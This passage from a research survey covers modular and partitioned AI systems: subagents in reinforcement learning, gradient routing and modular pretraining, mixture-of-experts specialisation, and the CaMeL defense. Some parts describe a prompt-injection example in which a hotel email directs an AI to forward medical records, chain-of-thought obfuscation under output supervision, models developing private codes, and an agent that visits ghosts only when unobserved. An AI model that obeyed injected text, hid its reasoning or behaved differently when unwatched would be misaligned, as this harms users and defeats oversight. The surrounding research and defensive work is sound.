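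Russell and Zimdars report that if every subagent learns by Sarsa, the system reaches a globally optimal policy. The system then behaves like one agent that maximises the sum of the rewards, so separate goals don't improve on an ideal undivided agent. Any advantage has to come from how the system learns. For example, Russell and Zimdars say that in some cases each subagent can ignore most of the inputs. A system with separate goals could then also end up with separate knowledge. The holiday example shows why this isn't always possible. The guardian's estimate for waiting depends on whether the assistant will later choose the mountains, and that may depend on appointments in a calendar the guardian doesn't read.

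Scores also give the arbitrator more information than recommendations do, which Russell and Zimdars count as an advantage of their approach. In the original version of the household example, neither part would recommend the lake, although it had the highest total score. The third module in Bisin and Iantchev's design can only pick one of the two recommendations, so it could not choose such a compromise.

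Dulberg and colleagues' four modules used Q-learning, so each learned as if it were in sole control. This may have caused their agent less trouble because its discount factor was only 0.5. If rewards after waiting count for half, the planner values waiting at 5 and the guardian at 4.5. The total of 9.5 is still too high, but it's below 12, so the assistant books the cottage. An agent that had to plan further ahead would give later rewards more weight, and the inflated estimates would do more damage.

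A subagent that others can outvote is in much the same position as a learner whose chosen actions somebody else changes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies such learners. It shows that being on-policy, which means evaluating the behaviour the learner is following, doesn't predict whether a learner adapts to the changes. Earlier experimenters had thought it explained why Sarsa, which is on-policy, took the changes into account and Q-learning ignored them. But one possible generalisation of Sarsa is also on-policy and ends up behaving like Q-learning. For a developer of a partitioned system, choosing a method by name is therefore less safe than checking that each part learns from the action the system executed, and not from the one the part proposed.

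### Parts that nobody designed

In all these systems, somebody decided in advance to divide the goals. *Selection processes for subagents*, a post presented as rough thoughts, discusses when training a neural network might create such a division without anyone planning it. It does not cover helpers that a network might create after becoming an optimiser itself, which is a better-known safety problem. Its five proposals share the idea that training tends to find solutions that work well and are easy to reach, and that a set of separate subagents might sometimes be such a solution.

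One proposal is that conflicting parts help a system respond quickly. An animal that waits to judge a predator's strength before preparing to fight or flee may respond too late. It can instead prepare both responses in parallel and choose between them once it knows. A network with few layers might do the same, because it has too few layers to wait for the missing fact and then plan. This requires that the fact arrive late, that the two plans share little computation, and that each be hard enough to need a search.

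The post suggests testing this by giving a network most of the information at the start and revealing the decisive variable only at the last layer. If the network computes both plans separately and the last layer selects one, that would be initial evidence for the proposal. But separate plans don't show separate goals, since an animal that prepares both to fight and to flee has the single goal of survival. To show separate goals, the experimenter would also have to find that the two parts still favour different actions when both have information about the predator's strength. Language models can also get around the limit on depth, because a model that writes out its reasoning can often find the decisive fact first and plan afterwards.

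A further argument is that small circuits are easier to find than large ones, because a circuit that needs fewer weights to have particular values occurs in more of the possible networks. Suppose each weight in a circuit must fall within the correct tenth of its range. A large circuit that serves four goals and depends on 60 weights then occurs in a fraction $10^{-60}$ of possible networks. Four independent circuits of 10 weights each, one for each goal, occur together in a fraction $10^{-40}$, which makes them $10^{20}$ times as common.

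The advantage disappears if the small circuits have to duplicate each other's work. If each of the four needs another 10 weights for its own search procedure, together they depend on 80 weights and become $10^{20}$ times rarer than the large circuit. Several goals could share the same planning machinery, so the argument supports small special-purpose modules better than small planners. The post lists as an open question how many parameters a goal-directed agent needs.

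Researchers could test the argument by varying how easily a task divides. A commenter on the post proposed giving a network two groups of numbers and asking for the median of all of them. If every number in group A is smaller than every number in group B, the network needs only the largest of A and the smallest of B. For {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13}, it averages 3 and 11 to get 7, the correct median. For {1, 4, 6} and {2, 3, 9}, the same shortcut averages 6 and 2 to get 4, but the median is 3.5. As the groups overlap more, the network needs more comparisons between them. If training favours small circuits, separate modules for the two groups should appear when the groups are far apart and gradually disappear as the groups get closer.

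The post's prediction of many modules with few channels between them fits *Talking Heads*, which found narrow routes between the layers of trained language models. But these routes aren't evidence of subagents, because modules connected this way don't need to have goals, just as a circuit that finds the largest of a group of numbers doesn't.

The post's third proposal, ecology internalisation, applies most directly to systems that learn by predicting people. Early humans had to foresee how members of their tribe would settle a dispute or divide food. Simulating each person's aims may predict this better than a list of rules, especially when the people are also predicting one another. A language model that learns to predict family arguments might similarly simulate a grandfather who wants to hike and a daughter who wants him to rest. If the model then uses these simulations to make its own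 decisions, it may act as though a committee were making them.

The doubtful step in the proposal is from simulating a goal to acting on it. A chess player can work out an opponent's best move without adopting the opponent's goal. The post raises the question of under what conditions models of other agents would become part of a system's own decision-making. To support the proposal, an experimenter would need to find separate representations of the grandfather's and the daughter's aims, and show that altering one representation changes the model's choices in a task that involves neither person. The post also predicts that separate models should disappear at some point as the group being modeled grows, because a network may need to represent the aims of each of three traders but can use averages for a market of thousands.

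Goals that change over time might also produce separate parts. If an animal always needs food but meets predators only in some periods, it may be easier to add a second subsystem for hiding than to rebuild the one that finds food. A mutation that damages one subsystem then leaves the other intact. This point about mutations is close to Bisin and Iantchev's argument and applies no better to gradient-trained networks. The point that adding a subsystem is easier to learn could apply to them, since developers train a language model on text and afterwards on other objectives such as helpfulness. The post leaves open whether the goals have to arrive one after another or whether separate parts would also form if the network faced them all from the start.

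An experimenter could test whether a network forms separate parts for separate goals by training identical networks on the same goals, some in sequence and others all at once, then damaging small groups of components to see whether each goal fails separately. Dulberg and colleagues' undivided agent had four needs that hardly interact, which makes it a favourable case for separation. When the level of one need got stuck, the agent lost control of the other three too. The network may not have separated the needs, but the reward formula could explain the failure equally well.

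If a network did develop slightly different copies of one decision procedure, the copies would not all benefit from being combined. Lee and colleagues proved that small variations on a logarithmic pool can't all be better off in the pool than alone, as measured by their log score. This might make a group of subagents unstable if its members could leave or resist. Training could still create such a group, because training doesn't depend on whether any part benefits.

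The post's last proposal is that opposed parts help a system do some tasks. Developers already pair an actor with a critic, ask models to debate each other, and train generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The post conjectures that strong pressure for performance could produce such opposition inside one network. But in a generative adversarial network, the developer gives the two sides opposed objectives. Ordinary training has a single loss, so it doesn't directly reward one part for making another fail. A network might still learn to look for faults in its own draft answers. Evidence for a subagent would have to show more, for example that the fault-finding part keeps objecting when objections no longer improve the answer.

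Conflicting parts might also come from imitating people. The post points out that people behave in some ways like a collection of agents with different objectives, and that a system trained to copy them could acquire the same pattern. If training also strongly rewards good planning, each copied objective might get its own planner. But the post leaves open whether the human brain contains subagents, and a single network with incomplete preferences could copy the pattern without containing separate agents.

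Another commenter argued that conflict would appear in any system with limited computation, whatever its architecture. A possible future is too complicated for a mind to consider whole, so the mind's preferences apply to thoughts about particular aspects of that future. For example, a week in the mountains is attractive when one thinks of the view and unattractive when one thinks of the altitude. The commenter considered it reasonable to call the two preferences subagents if the system plans towards whatever it currently prefers. On this account, though, the same machinery produces both preferences, so an engineer who removed the components behind the attraction would probably damage the aversion as well.

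## How can a system be built so that its parts know different things?

An engineer can remove a part of a network without much damage only if the knowledge it holds is stored in one place, but ordinary training spreads knowledge across the network. A designer who wants the household assistant's planner to work without the medical file therefore has to block the file in the text the planner reads, the weights it runs on, or the messages it receives.

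### Telling a model not to look

The easiest option is to leave the medical file in the planner's context window and instruct the planner to ignore it. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, explain why this can't guarantee that the file has no influence. Attention gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax, which never returns exactly zero for a finite score. The instruction adds tokens that can reduce the file's weight, but not to zero.

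That weight may be tiny. If the instruction scores 8 and the file scores 0, the file gets 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.03%. So the argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that enough gets through to change the holiday. On that point, Cheng and Song have only the experience of one of them, who wrote a long set of instructions that gave a chatbot three modes and barred personal material from two. They report that the material carried over anyway, and that this stopped once each mode had its own conversation. Because the designer was the only subject, this is weak evidence about how often such instructions fail.

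A developer who controls the model's code can build a real barrier by setting chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding attention weights exactly zero. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, masked attention this way so that the model couldn't use one document while processing another in the same training context. The mask also has to cover indirect routes, since it achieves little if the planner can't read the medical file but can read a summary of it.

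### Masking updates inside one network

Knowledge from training is harder to keep out of one part of a system, because nobody normally chooses which weights store it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduces a way to choose, by controlling which training examples can change which weights.

Training passes derivatives of the loss backwards through the network, towards the input. Gradient routing multiplies the derivative by a number $\alpha$ on each connection it crosses:

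$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a unit in the network, and the sum runs over the units $u$ that $v$ feeds into. With every $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary training. With an $\alpha$ of 0, the network learns nothing from the example through that connection but still uses the connection to make its prediction. The designer sets the $\alpha$ values separately for each kind of example.

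Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. To check the split, they trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same smudge for every digit from 0 to 4. Training on only one group of digits, without routing, doesn't produce this separation, because the resulting code is still good enough to redraw the other group.

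*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version called selective gradient masking. For example, if a developer reserves a block of weights for medicine, training goes as follows.

1. On text labelled medical, the whole network predicts the next tokens, and the training program computes the gradient for every weight as usual.
2. Before the update, the program sets the gradients of all weights outside the medical block to zero, so only the block changes.
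3. On text labelled non-medical, the program switches the block off before the network predicts, so the other weights learn to manage without it.
4. On text with no reliable label, the program trains everything normally.
5. When training ends, the developer can set the block's weights to zero.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the gradients are −0.6 for a medical weight and −0.4 for a general one. Ordinary training would raise the weights by 0.06 and 0.04. With the mask, the medical weight still rises by 0.06, but the general one does not change. The original method blocked derivatives partway through the network, which also distorted the gradients of weights further back and let some medical text update weights outside the block. Masking the gradients after they have all been computed avoids both problems.

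In a model of 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues used a mask to route 20 words connected with virology to 80 units in each of eight layers, and then deleted those units. Loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion had damaged the model generally. They repaired the model with a little training on web text and then tried to teach it virology again from two examples. Afterwards, loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the virology measurement barely changed the result, so the units had held knowledge of virology beyond those words.

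Shilov and colleagues got cleaner results on small models. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. They then deleted the reserved weights and retrained the model on data that was half biology. It needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or on neighbouring subjects such as medicine. A model treated with a standard method for suppressing knowledge after training needed 50 steps. Shilov and colleagues' method took about 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

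They also measured leakage directly, in a model trained on English and Spanish stories with Spanish as the language to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabeled, the remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Among models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

The low figure is surprising, since the program trains all the weights on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved block has learned some Spanish from labelled stories, it also helps predict unlabelled Spanish stories, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Shilov and colleagues found evidence that supports this explanation. Spanish text produced larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the other weights, even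 without a mask.

### Several removable blocks

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several topics in one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each topic beside every feed-forward network, and a label on the training text determines which module is used. They score each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through training and a score of 1 matches the finished model. They compare GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic with filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permitted topics, and with MaxEnt, which suppresses topics after training.

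| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.77 on a removed topic is consistent with successful removal, because a model that never read the topic scores 0.78. Both scores are high because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

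GRAM also came close to filtering in 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the experimenters removed half the labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on removed topics against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better), because filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text. The experimenters deliberately left the separation incomplete by letting half the batches of specialised text also update the shared weights, because this improves performance on the kept topics.

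Roland and colleagues tested sizes up to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest. Removal worked better in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on GRAM, has not applied it to its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

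Separate modules are manageable for topics but not for individual documents. Ghosal and colleagues solve this by giving each document its own random selection of units from a common pool. In their one-billion-parameter model, each layer has 500 shared units that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, 100 of which switch on for any given Wikipedia article. With about six million articles, each pool unit serves roughly 75,000 of them. A fact that appears in only one article therefore meets much less interference in that article's units than in the shared units, which every article updates. The article's units learn the fact first, which leaves no error for the shared units to learn it from.

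When the experimenters switched off an article's units and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most facts found only in the original article but kept facts that several articles shared. It also kept some facts found only in the original article. A model retrained without that article could usually supply the same facts, so they must be inferable from other text. Similarly, a planner could still guess at an operation after the grandfather's file was deleted if the calendar showed six weeks of physiotherapy.

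These methods separate knowledge in a narrower sense than their diagrams suggest. While a medical module is on, every later layer can read its output from the residual stream, so the separation is only between a copy of the network running with the module and a copy running without it. The household assistant would be partitioned if the guardian ran with the module and the planner ran without it, provided nobody pasted the medical file into the planner's context window. Shilov and colleagues do not expect their method to protect against that. The modules also don't have separate goals, since all of them learn to predict text.

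### Modules trained by different owners

When the parts are trained separately, their data never reaches the shared weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for organisations that can't hand over their data, such as hospitals.

Each data owner receives the same public model and copies its feed-forward networks to make a new expert. The owner trains this expert on private data and keeps the public expert and the attention layers frozen. The experts can later work together because each was trained alongside the same frozen model. A router scores each token against a vector for each expert and sends the token to the highest-scoring experts. Each owner starts with the average of their documents' embeddings as the expert's vector, then trains the vector together with the expert. The developer only has to stack the vectors to combine the experts, and can withdraw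 an expert by deleting it and its vector.

The combined model, with up to 37 billion parameters, did 41% better than the public model on average over 31 tasks. That figure measures how useful the experts are, not how well they stay separate. They are separate because of how the system is built. The private data changed only the expert and its vector, so deleting both removes all of the data's influence. For GRAM, tests support only an approximate version of this claim. The guarantee doesn't cover facts that also appear in the public data. If a newspaper in the public collection reported the grandfather's operation, the public expert may have learned about it. An optional step also weakens the guarantee a little. Owners can select public text that resembles their private data and use it to tune all the router vectors together, and the selection may reveal something about what they hold.

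The construction works less well when training has to change behaviour. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety built on a chat model of 7 billion parameters. Freezing the shared layers made these experts much worse. Morrison and colleagues suspect that learning new behaviour requires changes in attention, whereas learning facts mostly doesn't. Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes the shared layers during reinforcement learning and averages the resulting versions when it merges the experts. It scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for retraining everything together from an earlier stage. But the averaged layers contain changes from each expert trained with them unfrozen, so deleting the mathematics expert would leave its changes to those layers in place.

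BAR's safety expert looks like the household guardian. Adding it raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and barely changed the other scores. But it learned by imitating examples of refusals and acceptable answers, and the scores don't show that it is a subagent rather than just a cautious module.

### A planner that can't read and a reader that can't act

Suppose the hotel's confirmation email contains a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the family's medical records. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense called CaMeL, which gives two language models permission to read different things.

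The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from the hotel, extracts the arrival date, and adds it to the calendar. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. To get the date, the interpreter passes the email's text to the reading model, which has no access to any tools. The planning model never receives the email or the date. The hidden line can still make the reading model return a wrong date, but it can do nothing worse here because the plan is already fixed.

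A wrong value can be dangerous in other tasks, for example if the reader extracts the wrong address and the program sends the records there. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may see it, and checks the labels against a security policy before it calls a tool. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing such attacks, CaMeL solved 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a planner that can't read the email can't handle a request such as "do whatever the hotel asks" when the necessary steps depend on the email's contents.

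Some information still escapes. If a private number determines how many times the program repeats a visible action, anyone who counts the actions learns the number. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge these side channels, and they leave it to the people who deploy the system to write good policies.

CaMeL gives its two models separate knowledge and powers but the same goal, which is to serve the user's request. The same underlying model can play both roles. This separation is firmer than any of the earlier ones because conventional software, rather than the models' training, enforces it.

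### A reasoner and a speaker

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If people then train the model to give answers they like, the reasoning may also become more polished and less candid. Kokotajlo and Demski (2024), in *Why Don't We Just... Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, propose that one model, the Shoggoth, write the reasoning and another, the Face, read it and write the answer. (The Shoggoth is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, a common joke about what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner.) Tact, euphemism and perhaps deceit should then develop in the Face's weights, while the Shoggoth's reasoning should stay readable. A third model paraphrases the reasoning before the Face reads it, to scramble any private code the two might develop.

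The design keeps very little information from the Face, the part that speaks, because the Face reads everything the Shoggoth writes. The design tries to keep training pressure on the Face from reaching the Shoggoth, which does the reasoning.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, tested the problem that motivates the proposal. They penalised models only for what appeared in their answers, and the reasoning still became less revealing. They identify two causes. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so a habit learned for answers spreads to reasoning. Each answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, and training reinforces that reasoning.

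Separate models remove the first cause but not the second. If the guardian writes "the altitude could kill him" in its reasoning and the Face repeats it, upsetting the family, giving both models the resulting low score will train the guardian to leave the sentence out. The developer also has to keep the penalty for the answer from counting against the reasoning. Drori and colleagues tried remedies for both causes and got a better balance between readable reasoning and performance than with ordinary training. Whether the two models would then have separate goals depends on how each is scored. If the Shoggoth were scored for being right and the Face for being liked, their goals would begin to conflict.

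### Hiding the purpose as well as the facts

Designers deliberately separated goals long before language models. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton arrange learners in a hierarchy, like lords and vassals. Each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers, and two rules govern what passes between them.

Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its command, whether or not this serves the manager's own superior. For example, in an eight-by-eight maze with treasure in the west, if a manager mistakenly orders "go east" and the sub-manager obeys, the sub-manager gets its reward and the manager gets none. The manager learns to give better orders and the sub-manager learns to follow them, without either having to work out who caused the failure.

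Under information hiding, a manager gets only as much detail about the world as its own decisions require, and a sub-manager isn't told the goal its manager was given. A manager that chooses among the four quarters of the maze has to distinguish 4 positions, while the learner that takes the steps must distinguish 64. In Dayan and Hinton's maze experiments, the hierarchy explored more efficiently than a single learner using Q-learning and built a fuller map.

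Each level therefore has its own information and its own reward. In the example, the sub-manager prefers east even if it can see the treasure in the west, because it isn't rewarded for finding treasure. This is a goal conflict by the strict definition, and the arbitration rule is that the higher level commands the lower one. But the lower level's goals last only as long as its orders do, so this hierarchy resembles a closely managed subprocess more than a committee whose members have lasting goals of their own.

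In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a more durable division, between the brain's learning subsystem and its steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during life. Evolution has largely specified the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies drives such as hunger and pain, and sends signals that reward or punish what the learning subsystem does. It has some senses of its own but can't read learned concepts. Each brain forms the concept of a hotel booking in its own way, so nothing in the genome can refer to it.

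Byrnes proposes that trained predictors, which he calls thought assessors, connect the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. When someone imagines a narrow mountain path, one assessor forecasts a racing heart and another forecasts pleasure. The steering subsystem responds to these forecasts, although it has no concept of a path. The two subsystems can conflict, as when a person gives biscuits to a neighbour because they have learned to foresee that they will crave them later. Byrnes expects that some future AI systems will have this structure, but his evidence comes from neuroscience and others dispute parts of it. No one has built the whole system and measured how well its parts stay separate.

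Gradient routing has separated two aims in one small case. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost on random squares. The agent had two expert networks and a third network that mixed their outputs. When the trainers could see whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost, they let only the matching expert and the mixing network learn from the episode. They then used the diamond expert alone. It headed for diamonds even where the trainers could not check, and when they could check 5% of squares, it did about as well as other methods did with 30%. An agent trained the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when the trainers could see them and to visit nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

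Both experts saw the whole grid, so this is the case of two drives with the same senses. Each responded to the position of its own square, as a subagent would. But each move always had the same effect, so a well-trained reflex could have responded the same way.

| Design | What it keeps apart | Means | What still gets across | Separate goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore text | Nothing for certain | Competing text | Anything in the context window | No |
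| Gradient routing, selective masking, GRAM | A subject from a network with the block off | Masked updates | A little, through shared weights | Only in the grid world |
| Units for each document | Facts found in one document | Random selection from a pool | Whatever other documents imply | No |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's data | Separate training, frozen shared layers | The same facts in public text | No |
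| BAR | Most of one skill's training | Separate experts, averaged shared layers | Changes to the shared layers | Not shown |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text from the planner, tools from the reader | Two models and an interpreter | Extracted values, side channels | No |
| Shoggoth and Face | Pressure to please from the reasoner | Separate weights | Credit or blame for the answer | Possibly |
| Feudal learning | Higher aims from lower levels, detail from higher ones | Separate learners and rewards | Commands and rewards | Yes, while orders last |
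| Byrnes's two subsystems | Learned concepts from innate drives | Separate brain systems | Forecasts and reward signals | Yes, in his account |

### Why the barriers leak

Most entries in the fourth column involve shared weights or messages, which exist because the parts have to produce something together. Having each part learn all the general knowledge separately would avoid shared weights, but each would then have to learn English from its own small share of the text. In the children's-story experiment, Roland and colleagues tested a design whose topic experts had no common core, and it scored 0.25 on general stories.

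Most designers could limit the messages between parts more tightly than they do. A date within the year carries at most 8.5 bits of information, while a free-text reply of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry about 1,560. But small messages add up, and nine yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any day of the year. For this reason, CaMeL's interpreter tracks where values came from instead of relying on them to be short.

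Training then teaches the planner to use whatever information leaks through. If the family scores the planner on how the holiday turns out, and the guardian's scores or the wording of its replies contain any trace of the medical file, each update will strengthen the planner's response to that trace, even if nobody intends it. This will continue as long as the planner keeps making mistakes that the file would prevent.

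It also explains why masking works as well as it does, because once the reserved units supply a fact, learning it in the shared units brings no further improvement. A planner cut off from the medical file but scored on the grandfather's health would still do better if it learned what the file contains. Its designer could remove that incentive by scoring it only on how well it plans the holidays it is told to plan, which is Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding. But then the planner's score would also not depend on whether the grandfather should be in the mountains at all.

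## Do mixture-of-experts models contain subagents?

A mixture-of-experts model looks like an existing example of a partitioned system because a router chooses which of its experts process each token. In an ordinary model of this kind, any separation of knowledge or goals would have to come from training, since the designers don't assign individual experts a subject, such as medicine, or a goal.

### One token in one layer

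A mixture-of-experts layer has a set of small feed-forward networks, the experts, where an ordinary transformer layer has one large one. The router is a matrix that turns the token's current vector into one score per expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds a weighted sum of their outputs to the residual stream. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, write the weights and the output as

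$$g_j=\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{E}}e^{r_i}},\qquad y=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{E}}g_j\,f_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, $r_j$ is the score of expert $j$, $f_j(h)$ is that expert's output, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of selected experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest scores for each word. For "heart" in "the grandfather's heart operation", the router scores the experts 2, 1, 0 and −1, so only the first two run. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. For the next word, "operation", the scores might be −1, 0, 2 and 1, and the layer would run the third and fourth experts instead.

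Some models apply softmax to all the scores before selecting experts, as Do, Le and Tran (2026) note in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* The weights for "heart" would then be 0.64 and 0.24, unless the model rescales them to sum to one.

Real models have many more experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that appears in most of the studies below, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer. Each token therefore passes through 384 experts, and the next may pass through a largely different set.

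The selected experts all receive the same vector, add to the same stream, and share one training loss. An expert learns only from the tokens it runs on, so the experts can become different. But the two that run on "heart" both change to reduce the same error in predicting the next word.

Developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss, because otherwise the router tends to send almost everything to a few experts and the rest learn little. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) analyses a simple version, which adds up the squared differences between each expert's average share of the routing weight and an equal share. With four experts, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.45² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.27, and equal shares give a penalty of zero. The term affects how the router distributes inputs, but it doesn't give any expert its own objective.

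Requiring the router to use all the experts equally can prevent specialisation. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, point out that a small training batch may contain text on only a few subjects. If most of the text is medical, the router can balance its use of the experts only by sending medical words to every one.

### What do experts specialise in?

The best evidence for experts that specialise in a subject comes from increasing their routing weights. Do and colleagues searched each of ten models, with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, for the expert that was most active on mathematics questions and mostly processed the informative words in them. They tripled that expert's routing weight and tested the model on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. All ten models did better than their unmodified versions, by 3% to 45%, but the comparison doesn't show how much boosting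 a different expert would have helped. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that adjusting the weights of subject experts raised accuracy by about 2% on average across three models, while adjusting the experts with the largest effect on the output, whatever their subject, raised it by 3%.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted exam questions into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and listed the experts that three models used most in each. The overlap between two domains' lists, meaning the number of experts on both divided by the number on either, averaged 0.87. Two lists of eight experts that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains used nearly the same experts. In each layer they examined closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received 30% to 70%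 of the routing weight. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts received 67%.

The committee's experts repeatedly handled words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many experts depending on context. Wang, Xu and colleagues concluded that specialisation is much less common than people believe.

Their method probably exaggerates the overlap. They usually recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt, and exam questions in the same format tend to end alike. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a model can use nearly the same experts while it reads unrelated prompts and different ones once it starts to write. Format also affects which neurons inside the experts contribute most. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that multiple-choice and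 free-form texts in the same category shared only 35% of these neurons on average, whereas two samples in the same format shared more than 60%.

Still, some experts seem to matter for every subject. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found the same few highly influential experts whether the input was English, Chinese, mathematics or code. Without them, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 produced repetitive text and could no longer reason.

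Other researchers think that experts specialize more narrowly than by subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had made its largest contributions and asked it to describe the expert's job in one sentence. They then tested whether that description could be used to distinguish new examples of the expert's work from examples of other experts' work. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine", and a third continues lists of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) likewise found experts that deal mainly with front-end web code, not with code in general.

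A single expert can have several such jobs. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues identified the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into 11 clusters on average, compared with one for an expert with a single coherent subject and about 17 for a random selection of features. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated jobs can share an expert because they rarely come up together and so don't interfere. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' neat descriptions if the 20 strongest passages show only an expert's main job.

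Zhou and colleagues' results can explain why some researchers find experts that specialise in a subject and others don't. In six models, the team selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each of nine kinds of text, including medical text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance. Most of the neurons selected for only one kind of text were in a minority of the experts, and the router favoured those experts for that kind of text. But the same experts also contained neurons for other subjects, so no expert was devoted to medicine alone.

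### Switching experts off and forcing them on

An expert can be highly active without the answer depending on it. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tested this for individual facts. They made use of the way a model often answers a question correctly in one language but not in another. For example, it may name *Homo habilis* as the species first associated with making stone tools when asked in English, but give a wrong answer in another language.

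Researchers asked two models hundreds of factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts that received more weight when the model answered correctly than when it didn't, excluding experts that were active on many questions. They then switched off the remaining experts, about 20 out of roughly 6,000, and asked the question again. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

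| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

These experts clearly matter for particular facts, not just for answering questions in general. But the method works only for facts the model knows unreliably, and it was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. In about 4% of cases, switching experts off turned a wrong answer into a right one, which suggests that the model can retrieve some facts in more than one way. Bandarkar and colleagues don't know whether the experts store a fact or only help retrieve it. In a brief trial, boosting the experts didn't help the model answer in the languages where it had failed.

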